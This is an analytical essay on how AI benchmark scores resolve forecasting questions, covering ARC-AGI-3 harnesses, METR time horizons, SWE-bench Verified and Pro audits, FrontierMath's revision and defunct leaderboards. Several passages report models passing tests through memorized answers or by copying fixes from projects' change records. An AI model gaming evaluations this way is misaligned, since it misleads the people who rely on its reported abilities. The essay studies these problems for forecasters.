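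Metaculus's scoring partly accounts for easy final weeks. The community's Baseline score on Barnett's question was 55.3, averaged over the three years it was open. Metaculus also sets a "spot" scoring time and grades only the forecasts standing at that moment. For MATH, this was 15 December 2021, two days after the question opened. A grade for that forecast is a much better measure of foresight than a grade for one made in December 2024.

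Some questions reach this stage years before they resolve. Alongside Barnett's question, Metaculus lists two about the hard subset of QuALITY, the test of understanding long texts. In late 2025, users expected a best score of 96.9% by January 2030 and 99.1% by January 2040. The extra ten years add only 2.2 points to the expected score. Much of the remaining uncertainty may be about how many test items in the subset have faulty answer keys.

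### ARC-AGI-3 in six months

ARC-AGI-3 went from almost impossible for AI models to almost solved in about six months, at least under one set of rules. It consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so a system must explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. People can solve all of the games. Leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for that model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

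ARC Prize had run the model with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, in this case by showing it the game and passing on its moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. Thirty-seven points of the higher score depended on what the model could remember, but the harness doesn't work out the rules of any game. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far in crediting the software for the higher score.

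ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, every increase in effort improves the score. With the adapter, the medium and extra-high settings tie, and the high setting scores better than the maximum setting. Someone who saw only the adapter's scores could not tell that more reasoning helped.

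By late November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also quotes Samuel Albanie's verdict that "arc-agi-3 is dead". The new model gained 7.6 points on the standard setup and was still almost 30 points below the top score, but on the adapted setup the earlier model had left room for a gain of at most 0.1 points.

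Suppose someone had asked in March 2026 what the best score on ARC-AGI-3 would be a year later. If the resolution criteria allowed any harness, forecasters would have known the answer to within a tenth of a point by September, six months before the question resolved. If the criteria required the standard harness, the answer would still have been uncertain in December.

A question writer who didn't specify which results count would also have to account for ARC Prize's separate competition. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. In the competition for the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in one year.

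### When scores pass the top answer range

A market's answer ranges can stop distinguishing between scores long before the benchmark saturates. Manifold copied AI Digest's question about the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 and gave traders a set of score ranges, the highest being anything above 30%. When OpenAI announced a score of 32%, the market resolved to that range, although about two-thirds of the problems remained unsolved.

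The replacement, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, divides the scale into 0–35%, 35–40%, 40–45%, 45–50%, 50–65% and 65–100%. Its creators explained that AI had "already exceeded expectations" and promised another market, with finer ranges at the top, if scores looked likely to pass 50%.

Traders argued about whether OpenAI's 32% score for o3-mini on FrontierMath should have counted. One objected that Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, had measured less than half that score for the same model, so OpenAI's number wasn't comparable with anyone else's. Another replied that the question was about AI systems, which include the software around the model and any extra computing it uses.

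The rules mostly support the second trader. They allow tools and repeated attempts, as long as an automatic grader doesn't pick out the correct answer and the computing costs no more than paying a person to do the same work. But they also make AI Digest the resolution source, and the first market had resolved without its clear ruling. The trader who defended the result admitted that someone might have to undo it.

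AI Digest's final figure was 40.7%, near the bottom of the new scale. At one point, traders had given the 40–45% range a 12% chance and the 65–100% range a 38% chance.

Metaculus avoided the problem of scores outgrowing the answer ranges by letting users forecast any score on a continuous scale. Users still had trouble predicting how high the score would be. In early 2025, 15 forecasters on Metaculus' version of the question (2024) had a median forecast of 65.7% and gave a 75% chance to a score above 52%. The median later fell to 42.4%, close to the result.

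### A measure with no top score

METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum because its unit is time instead of a percentage. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR calculates it as follows:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks, it has to use estimates.
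2. It runs the model six times on each task, and people check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. It fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve to the results, which predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for the stricter version.

One way to write the curve is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b·log₂(h/t))), where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and b is 0.6, the model has a 65% chance of success on a five-hour task, 50% on a ten-hour task and 35% on a twenty-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is about two hours.

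A model's 50% horizon is based on its average success across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR could in principle extend the measure indefinitely by adding longer tasks, but someone has to write each task and find out how long it takes a person, which gets slow and expensive when a task takes several weeks. METR noted in its February 2026 progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, it introduced a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, but acknowledged that this too had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

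The horizon estimate becomes very sensitive to the measured success rate when the benchmark has no tasks longer than the model's horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of twenty tasks that each take a person 16 hours. With b still at 0.6, its 50% horizon is about 43 hours, well beyond any task it has tried. But the standard error of a success rate measured on twenty tasks is about 10 points. A true rate of 60% would imply a horizon of 26 hours, and 80% would imply 79 hours. METR would also have to estimate b, which adds uncertainty.

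METR's real estimates have the same problem. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. The method of analysis also matters more when few tasks are still too hard for the models. In March 2026, METR reported that fixing one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. On 8 May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

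The 80% horizon, which the LEAP panel forecasts, should remain measurable for longer because it falls among shorter tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

Even where there are plenty of tasks, a doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rises. Outside that range, the relationship is close to the straight line that METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold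 increases. This is a reason to be careful with long-run trend lines, since some early doublings were easy.

By the summer, METR could no longer use its tasks to set an upper limit on the best models' abilities. In June 2026, it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a limit quickly. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find the limit by testing alone. METR judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, based partly on information Anthropic supplied.

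For Mythos 5.2, METR relied mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. In its November 2026 summary, METR called the model "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. That judgment may be correct, but it wouldn't resolve a forecasting question whose answer must be a number of hours.

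METR updated its time-horizon chart on 20 November with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original doubling time of seven months. The models still fell short of people on work that required judgement.

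If a working week means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the new figure is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well below her later guess of more than 100 hours.

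## Can a contaminated or faulty test settle a forecast?

A forecasting question resolves correctly when someone follows its criteria and enters the figure published by the resolution source, even if that figure does not measure what the question's author wanted to know. For example, Manifold's FrontierMath market resolved according to whatever score AI Digest reported. Mistakes in the benchmark's answer key could make that resolution a poor guide to AI's mathematical ability without making it incorrect.

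Faulty tasks usually lower a model's benchmark score. Contamination, the presence of the benchmark's tasks or answers in the model's training data, raises it because the model can reproduce memorized answers instead of solving the tasks. Both can affect the same score, and people outside the company that trained the model can't easily separate the two effects.

### Which MATH scores counted

Even with a sound test, the answer can depend on which results the rules allow. When Steinhardt checked his 2023 forecast for MATH, the score that counted was 69.6%. The paper that reported this score also described a method that improved performance by about 10%, but the researchers had trained that system on data that the question ruled out. In August 2023, another paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. This was too late for Steinhardt's deadline of 30 June. Barnett's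 question about the end of 2024 was still open, and a reader of Steinhardt's review asked whether the new score would count for it.

Someone who had helped collect MATH's human scores replied that it wouldn't. The people tested had no calculators, and a short program can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers, which shows little about reasoning. A critic of the ban thought the distinction was artificial, because a neural network could in theory learn to do a calculator's job internally.

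Banning tools makes sense if the aim is to measure problem-solving. It is less useful for learning what AI can do in practice, where systems usually have the tools that AI Digest's survey allowed. Either rule can work if forecasters know it in advance. The choice made a difference of almost 15 points, but Metaculus's ban was in a comment from early 2022, and the reader couldn't find it in the question itself.

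A ban on certain training data is harder to enforce, since outsiders rarely know what a model has trained on. The 2023 paper disclosed how its model was trained, so Steinhardt could exclude the result. Forecasters who answered AI Digest's question about SWE-bench Verified had no such disclosure.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem, looks through the project's code and writes a change. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The original code fails the first set, which a correct fix should pass. The second set checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its change passes every test.

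The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was 88% for the end of 2025, and Metaculus users at one point expected 90.2%, but the result was 80.9%.

Forecasters had reason to trust the benchmark. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older set and keeping the 500 that seemed sound. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) also said that human annotators had verified the tasks.

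In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a new audit. It covered 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark, which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, which is 82 of them:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned. A working solution that used another name would fail.
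- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One task asked for a fix to a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered two other faults as well.
- Seven tasks had other problems.

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full set. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would solve the other 418 and score 83.6%. A model would need to solve 440 tasks, including at least 22 of the flawed ones, to reach the forecast of 88%. That 83.6% ceiling would account for 4.4 of the 7.1 points by which forecasters overshot, and the record of 80.9% would be equivalent to solving about 97% of the sound tasks.

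### Is 84% really a ceiling?

Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks explained the shortfall. It cited estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, and it had found that 87% of all the tasks had been solved by at least one model.

On the full set, 87% is 435 tasks, 17 more than the 418 sound ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch uses only the 484 tasks that run reliably on its computers. If the 87% refers to those, it is about 421 tasks, still slightly more than 418. Some models must therefore have passed a few of the tests that OpenAI's reviewers considered badly flawed.

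The 87% combines successes from many models, so a single model might not have been able to score that high. Each model had its own chance to guess an unstated function name, and some may also have reproduced answers from their training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers thought almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`. The task description didn't ask for this setting, but the model's reasoning included the fact that the software's developers had added it at around that time.

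If GPT-5.2 could solve all 418 sound tasks in addition to those 31, it would score about 90%. The highest score a model can reach on this benchmark therefore depends partly on what it has memorized.

By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting a score well above all of these figures. *SWE-bench*, an online summary of results from the company's system card, lists Mythos Preview at 93.9%, averaged over five runs. That is about 470 of the 500 tasks, so even if the model passed every sound task, it must also have passed more than 50 of the 82 flawed ones.

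Anthropic checked whether memorization could explain the improvement. An AI auditor estimated the probability that each solution came from memory, mainly by looking for code and comments that matched the original word for word. Anthropic then removed the suspicious tasks from every model's score. At its reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of tasks, depending on the version of SWE-bench, but reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by no more than 3.5 points.

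The check is good evidence that Mythos Preview is a better programmer than Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8%. It is weaker evidence that 93.9% is achievable without leaked answers. A model that remembers only the name of a setting may write the rest of the solution itself, leaving little copied text for the auditor to find. But a model might also pass a flawed task without remembering anything, by guessing a name from the project's naming conventions. So 84% is better treated as the point where further gains become hard to interpret than as a strict limit.

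Uncertainty about the ceiling also affects other estimates. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had a method for converting SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons, which turned the rise from 80.8% to 93.9% into a jump from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method because, without a known ceiling, the results "could really be anything".

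### What the models remembered

OpenAI also tested for contamination directly. It used GPT-5 to probe three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, on every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had access to the answers and 15 turns to draw out task-specific information, and a separate model judged how much the replies revealed.

All three models had been exposed to at least some of the material. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task when given part of a sentence from its description. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the right file and reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of a task's description and solution when given only its identification number.

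Brand and Denain had already rated the benchmark's contamination risk as "High" in a review for Epoch AI. The tasks come from public projects that companies often use as training data, so a model could have seen the solutions without anyone intending it to cheat.

OpenAI's examples show that the models had memorized some tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. The report gives no count of contaminated tasks, and a model that can reproduce a fix from memory might also have been able to work it out. OpenAI also had a commercial interest, because models from its rival Anthropic had held the record for most of the benchmark's history. But its report includes the exchanges with the models, so readers can compare their answers with the original fixes.

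### Did forecasters misjudge AI or the test?

The score alone isn't enough to explain why forecasts were too high. Let *a* be the share of sound tasks a model solves and *m* the share of flawed tasks it passes through memory or luck. Its score is 0.836*a* + 0.164*m*. A model that solves 97% of the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones scores about 81%, as does a model that solves 85% of the sound tasks and passes 60% of the flawed ones. If the best model of 2025 was like the first, forecasters were mostly wrong about the test, but if it was like the second, they also expected too much from AI.

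The formula is still too simple, because models can also memorize solutions to sound tasks, and then *a* would be too high an estimate of their real ability.

Other scores suggest that forecasters were partly wrong about AI as well. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% for mid-2025, but the best score at that time was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project. That was nine points below the supposed ceiling, so models were still failing many sound tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 74% in Epoch AI's own run (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.2*). Even if it passed none of the flawed tasks, it must have failed more than a tenth of the sound ones.

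But the forecasters would have looked only a little too optimistic if AI Digest had asked when a model would reach 88%. Anthropic reported 93.9% in early April 2026, so a model passed that mark no more than about fourteen weeks after the date in the question. Memorized answers may account for part of that later gain and part of the earlier 80.9%.

Forecasters probably overestimated AI's programming ability somewhat, and also overestimated how well the test could measure it. People who lowered all their forecasts of AI progress because of the miss probably overcorrected.

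It also affected individual scores. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came tenth out of 413 people in the survey, and he did worst relative to the others on the SWE-bench Verified question, where he forecast too high a score.

### Passing the tests and fixing the software

Tests can also accept work that isn't good enough. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a study in which four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. They approved 68% of the human-written changes.

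METR used that 68% as its baseline, so a model whose changes won approval 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were about 24 points lower than the models' automatic test scores. The reviewers would have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

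METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't do better work. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. Still, someone who forecast 80% and took it to mean that AI would fix 80% of real software problems would have been wrong even if the score had been exactly 80%.

One of METR's findings seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. Maintainers also reviewed 31 AI changes that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid solution for only one task. But METR's failures came from several models, including older ones that failed many sound tasks, while OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. Maintainers might also reject a working solution because of its style. With only 27 tasks, METR's result is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%.

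### Who ran the model

The answer to a benchmark question can also depend on whose measurement counts. In Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5.2 with three rival or earlier models from the last quarter of 2025, the highest score on SWE-bench Verified was 77%, about four points below the figure that AI Digest accepted. If the question had required an independent run by Epoch AI, the forecasters would probably have missed by about 11 points instead of 7.

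According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, leaving out tasks that didn't run properly on their systems. A model that solved 75% of 477 tasks, or about 358, would score 71.6% on the full set if it failed the other 23.

In practice, the effect is usually much smaller. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks, and at least one model has solved 11 of them elsewhere. Excluding these tasks changes GPT-5 mini's score by a tenth of a point.

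The software around the model can matter far more. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI's possible explanations for the gap between its own FrontierMath result for o3-mini and OpenAI's 32%. OpenAI may have used better supporting software, given the model more computing power, or tested it on a different set of problems. Epoch AI couldn't tell which, because it didn't know enough about OpenAI's methods.

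Independent testers change their methods too. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its software for SWE-bench Verified and raised its limits on how much text a model could process. The same models scored significantly higher. A question that resolves on Epoch AI's results doesn't depend on how a company chooses to test its own model, but forecasters still have to guess whether Epoch AI will change its setup.

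### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, as reported in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026).

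OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The top score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249.

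The calculation that gave a ceiling of 84% for SWE-bench Verified fails here. The ceiling would be 72.6% with 200 broken tasks and 65.9% with 249, but the top score was already above both. One reason is that some broken tasks have tests that check too little and accept incomplete work. The human reviewers found this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI agents in 4.1%. Counting all of those tasks as passed raises the ceiling to only 75% or 77%, which is still below the top score. The best model must therefore also have passed at least 25 or so tasks that had overly strict tests or misleading descriptions.

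Copying may explain some of this. The company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models found solutions in the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI prevents such copying on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the records of later changes and cutting off internet access.

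A wrong test can reward a model for copying. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, another LessWrong post, describes a task in which a program must check that a value is not in a list. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, so the correct answer is "true", but the test requires "false" because the project's original code contained a mistake. To pass, a model has to copy that mistake instead of following the instructions.

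VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) describes another audit, in which the company Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 randomly chosen tasks and had an AI judge decide whether the solutions really worked. Datacurve estimated that the benchmark's tests had rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones.

If those rates applied to every model, a system that solved a share *p* of the tasks would score 0.76*p* + 0.085(1 − *p*). A real success rate of 60% would appear as 49%, and a real rate of 70% as about 56%, so any measured improvement would be about a third smaller than the real one. But a perfect system would score 76%, which is below the actual record. So either stronger models have correct solutions rejected less often than Datacurve found, or they benefit from memory and copying, or the 30 tasks were unrepresentative.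 Datacurve was also promoting its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of about 1% or less.

### The revision of FrontierMath

In *FrontierMath* (November 2024), the benchmark's creators, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, estimated that about 1 in 20 of its problems needed correction, based on second reviews of a random sample. The true figure turned out to be about eight times as high.

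On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the main set (Tiers 1–3) and 12 in the harder Tier 4. It removed another 5 from the main set and 7 from Tier 4, which left 338 of the original 350.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models ranked in a similar order on the new version of FrontierMath but scored higher "across the board". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that relies partly on a secondary leaderboard, reports that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35% on the old version to 72.5% on the new one.

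OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 40.3% on the main set, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Epoch AI now gives GPT-5.2 a mathematics score of 67%, almost certainly on the revised Tiers 1–3.

The rise is about as large as one would expect if correct answers had counted as wrong under the old answer key. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the main set. If correct answers to all of these had counted as wrong, the highest possible score would have been about 57%, and a model that scored 40.3% would have solved 70% of the sound problems, close to the 67% on the revised set. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI and Epoch AI ran the model separately, but it suggests that much of the apparent difficulty in 2025 came from errors in the answer key.

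Contamination was a concern for FrontierMath too, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI withheld some, however, and a model that had trained on the answers should do much better on the problems OpenAI could see. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found the opposite for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 that it didn't.

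Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the same check for GPT-5.4 Pro. On Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI had held back the solutions to only 53 of these problems. With so few, the check would reliably detect only a gap of well over 15 points, so it can rule out a very large leak but not a modest one.

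GPT-5.4 Pro also seems to have solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author didn't know the paper existed, so the problem tested literature search more than intended. This wasn't contamination in the usual sense, and a human mathematician might do the same.

### Forecasts settled on the old version

AI Digest's question resolved at 40.7%, and the later revision doesn't make that wrong. It was the best score on the test that existed at the end of 2025. But the forecasters would look very different if the corrected test had been available:

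| Forecast of the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Distance from 40.7% (old version) | Distance from 67% (GPT-5.2, revised version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | 40% | 0.7 points too low | 27 points too low |
| Metaculus, early 2025 | 65.7% | 25 points too high | 1.3 points too low |
| Metaculus, later median | 42.4% | 1.7 points too high | 24.6 points too low |

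The reversal is even clearer on Manifold. At one point, its traders thought the 65–100% range was about three times as likely as the range that actually won. On the revised test, 65–100% would have won, and the traders' forecast at that point would have had a logarithmic score of −0.97 instead of −2.12.

The corrected result might have been higher than 67%, because OpenAI had also released the more capable GPT-5.2 Pro before the end of the year. The survey's median would then have been even further off.

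The people who forecast 65% still do not deserve a better score, because they had agreed to predict a published number, and that number was 40.7%. Some may have expected a high score for bad reasons, but their mistake was largely about the quality of the answer key, which they had no practical way to check, rather than about how well AI would do mathematics. If they responded by expecting slower progress in 2026, the feedback made them worse forecasters. Those who forecast 40% scored well and may have become too confident that they understood the pace of progress.

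Such corrections will often arrive after a short-horizon question has closed. OpenAI points out that better models make it easier to find flaws in a benchmark, because they can inspect tasks and failed attempts in more detail. The models that could have helped check the 2025 answers may not have existed until 2026.

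## What happens when a test or leaderboard is withdrawn or revised before the question resolves?

Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath more than five months after the date in AI Digest's question, so the old answer could stand. Other tests change or disappear while a question is still open, and then someone has to choose how to settle it. Suppose a question asks for the top score on a public leaderboard on 31 December, but the owner closes the site in July. The person resolving the question has five main options:

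- Use an archived copy of the site. The figure will be authentic but five months old, and it may be too low because a record can only rise.
- Accept a substitute, such as another leaderboard or a newer version of the test. It will be more current, but its owner may count different results.
- Estimate what the original site would have shown. This takes personal judgement, which benchmark questions are supposed to avoid.
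- Wait, in case someone revives the site or publishes the missing figure.
- Close the question without an answer. Nobody gets an unfair score, but nobody gets any feedback either.

### Metaculus's rules

If Metaculus administrators judge a resolution source to be "defunct, obsolete, or inadequate", they first look for a "functional equivalent", unless the question's criteria rule that out. A substitute works when the source is just a convenient way to look up a fact, as a leaderboard usually is, but not when the question is about what a particular organisation will say, such as how OpenAI will rate the dangers of its own models.

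If there is no good substitute, administrators either resolve the question as "ambiguous" or annul it. They call it ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for example because the expected data source has gone. They annul it when the facts are clear but the question didn't allow for them. Metaculus's example of the second is a question that wrongly assumes a data source will keep the same methodology. By these definitions, a vanished leaderboard would usually make a question ambiguous, and a rewritten benchmark could get it annulled. Forecasters get no score in either case. Before April 2023, Metaculus called both outcomes "ambiguous".

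Administrators can also clarify a question while it is open, preferably early, so that people have time to adjust their forecasts. They demand stronger evidence from anyone who first complains about the wording after the question has closed. They may change a resolution that was wrong "given the information available at the time". The later FrontierMath corrections probably wouldn't meet that condition. For a few especially important questions, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council, one or more people with authority to decide the answer.

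### The closure of Papers with Code

Papers with Code was a free website that linked machine-learning papers to their software and listed the best results on each benchmark. It had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*. Its owner, Meta, shut it down in July 2025. CodeSOTA, a company that offers a replacement, gives the date as about July 24 or 25 in *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*.

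An administrator can still download the old data to check a record from before the closure, but can't use it to settle a question about December 2025. Some data also seems to be missing after the move. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, Arnaud reported that datasets he had uploaded to the site were not on Hugging Face, where visitors were now being sent, and that nobody had told him about the shutdown.

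By 2026, Niels, an engineer at Hugging Face, was building a new version of the site. AI agents read the papers and compile the leaderboards, and he checks the results. Even if every entry is accurate, the new site may have different rules about which results to list, so its top score could differ from the one the old site would have shown.

It isn't clear how many forecasting questions depended on Papers with Code. Any question that used it only to find the best published score could still be resolved from papers and company announcements, though with more work. Barnett's MATH question was unaffected because Metaculus had resolved it almost seven months earlier.

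Two other Metaculus questions look more likely to have been affected by the closure, though the dates only weakly support this. *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), which is about MMLU, each asked for the record on a series of dates. Both opened on 4 July 2022 and closed on 29 June 2025. That autumn, both were still marked "waiting to be resolved", with no reason given.

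The MMLU question was due to resolve on 30 June. The MATH question was due on 29 June, but Metaculus later moved it to 29 August. Both original dates fell more than three weeks before Papers with Code closed, so the closure can't explain why Metaculus missed them. The closure may have lengthened the delay, but a shortage of staff time or a dispute about which scores counted could also have done so.

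Forecasters on the MATH question could still estimate the answer roughly. Barnett's question had resolved at 94.8% in January, so under the same rules the June figure had to lie between that and 100%. But the forecasters couldn't work out their scores, because a narrow forecast centered on 95% would score far worse if the answer was 99% than if it was 95%.

### How AI Digest resolved its 2025 survey

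AI Digest resolved ten of the eleven questions in its survey, though several of the sources had changed by the end of the year. It usually accepted the nearest available figure, and some of those decisions greatly affected how good the forecasts looked.

Four questions asked whether OpenAI would report higher danger ratings under its preparedness framework. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced that framework with one that tracked three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Two of the questions had already resolved "yes" because OpenAI had rated its Deep Research system medium for cybersecurity and its o3-mini model medium for autonomy.

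In May, AI Digest announced that the other two would resolve as ambiguous. OpenAI no longer rated persuasion, and instead dealt with that risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations into misuse. It had also dropped the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the nearest replacement covered only biological and chemical risks.

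AI Digest later changed its mind about the second of these and resolved it "yes". That was reasonable, since Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old framework's standard for a high rating. But the median forecaster had given this outcome only a 30% chance. The median forecasts on the remaining two questions had a good average Brier score of 0.14, and this one decision about a substitute raised the average to 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%.

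AI Digest could also have resolved the persuasion question "no". The question asked whether OpenAI would report a high rating by 31 December, and OpenAI hadn't. That answer would have followed the wording exactly, but it would have rewarded people because OpenAI stopped rating the risk, when forecasters had reasonably assumed it would continue.

The same question can also have different outcomes on different sites. AI Digest resolved its question about high CBRN risk as "yes", but in mid-2026, months after the deadline, Metaculus' copy, *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*, still displayed a 10% chance. Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025* still displayed 15%. Metaculus had resolved its copy of the autonomy question, *OpenAI flags medium AI model autonomy risk by 2025*, as "yes".

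The RE-Bench question asked for the best score on the "original 7" tasks, but it was resolved using the average of 1.13 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored on only five of them. If the model had scored 0 on both missing tasks, its average over all seven would have been 0.81. If it had reached the estimated maximum on both, the average could have been as high as about 1.5. The median forecast of 1.1 was close to the published score. It would have been at least as close to the seven-task score only if the model had averaged between about 0.92 and 1.13 on the two missing tasks. According to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten 1.13 if anyone had tested them.

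A missing task did much less harm on Cybench. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* specified the "original 40 tasks", but Anthropic ran only 39, as Planned Obsolescence points out. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those, or 82%. The missing task would have made its score 80% or 82.5%, which fall in the same answer range on Manifold.

The question about OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was harder to resolve because the test changed. Epoch AI quotes Greg Burnham as saying that a July 2025 update altered most of the tasks and that about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web data. New results came from a version called OSWorld-Verified, but the survey had asked about the original.

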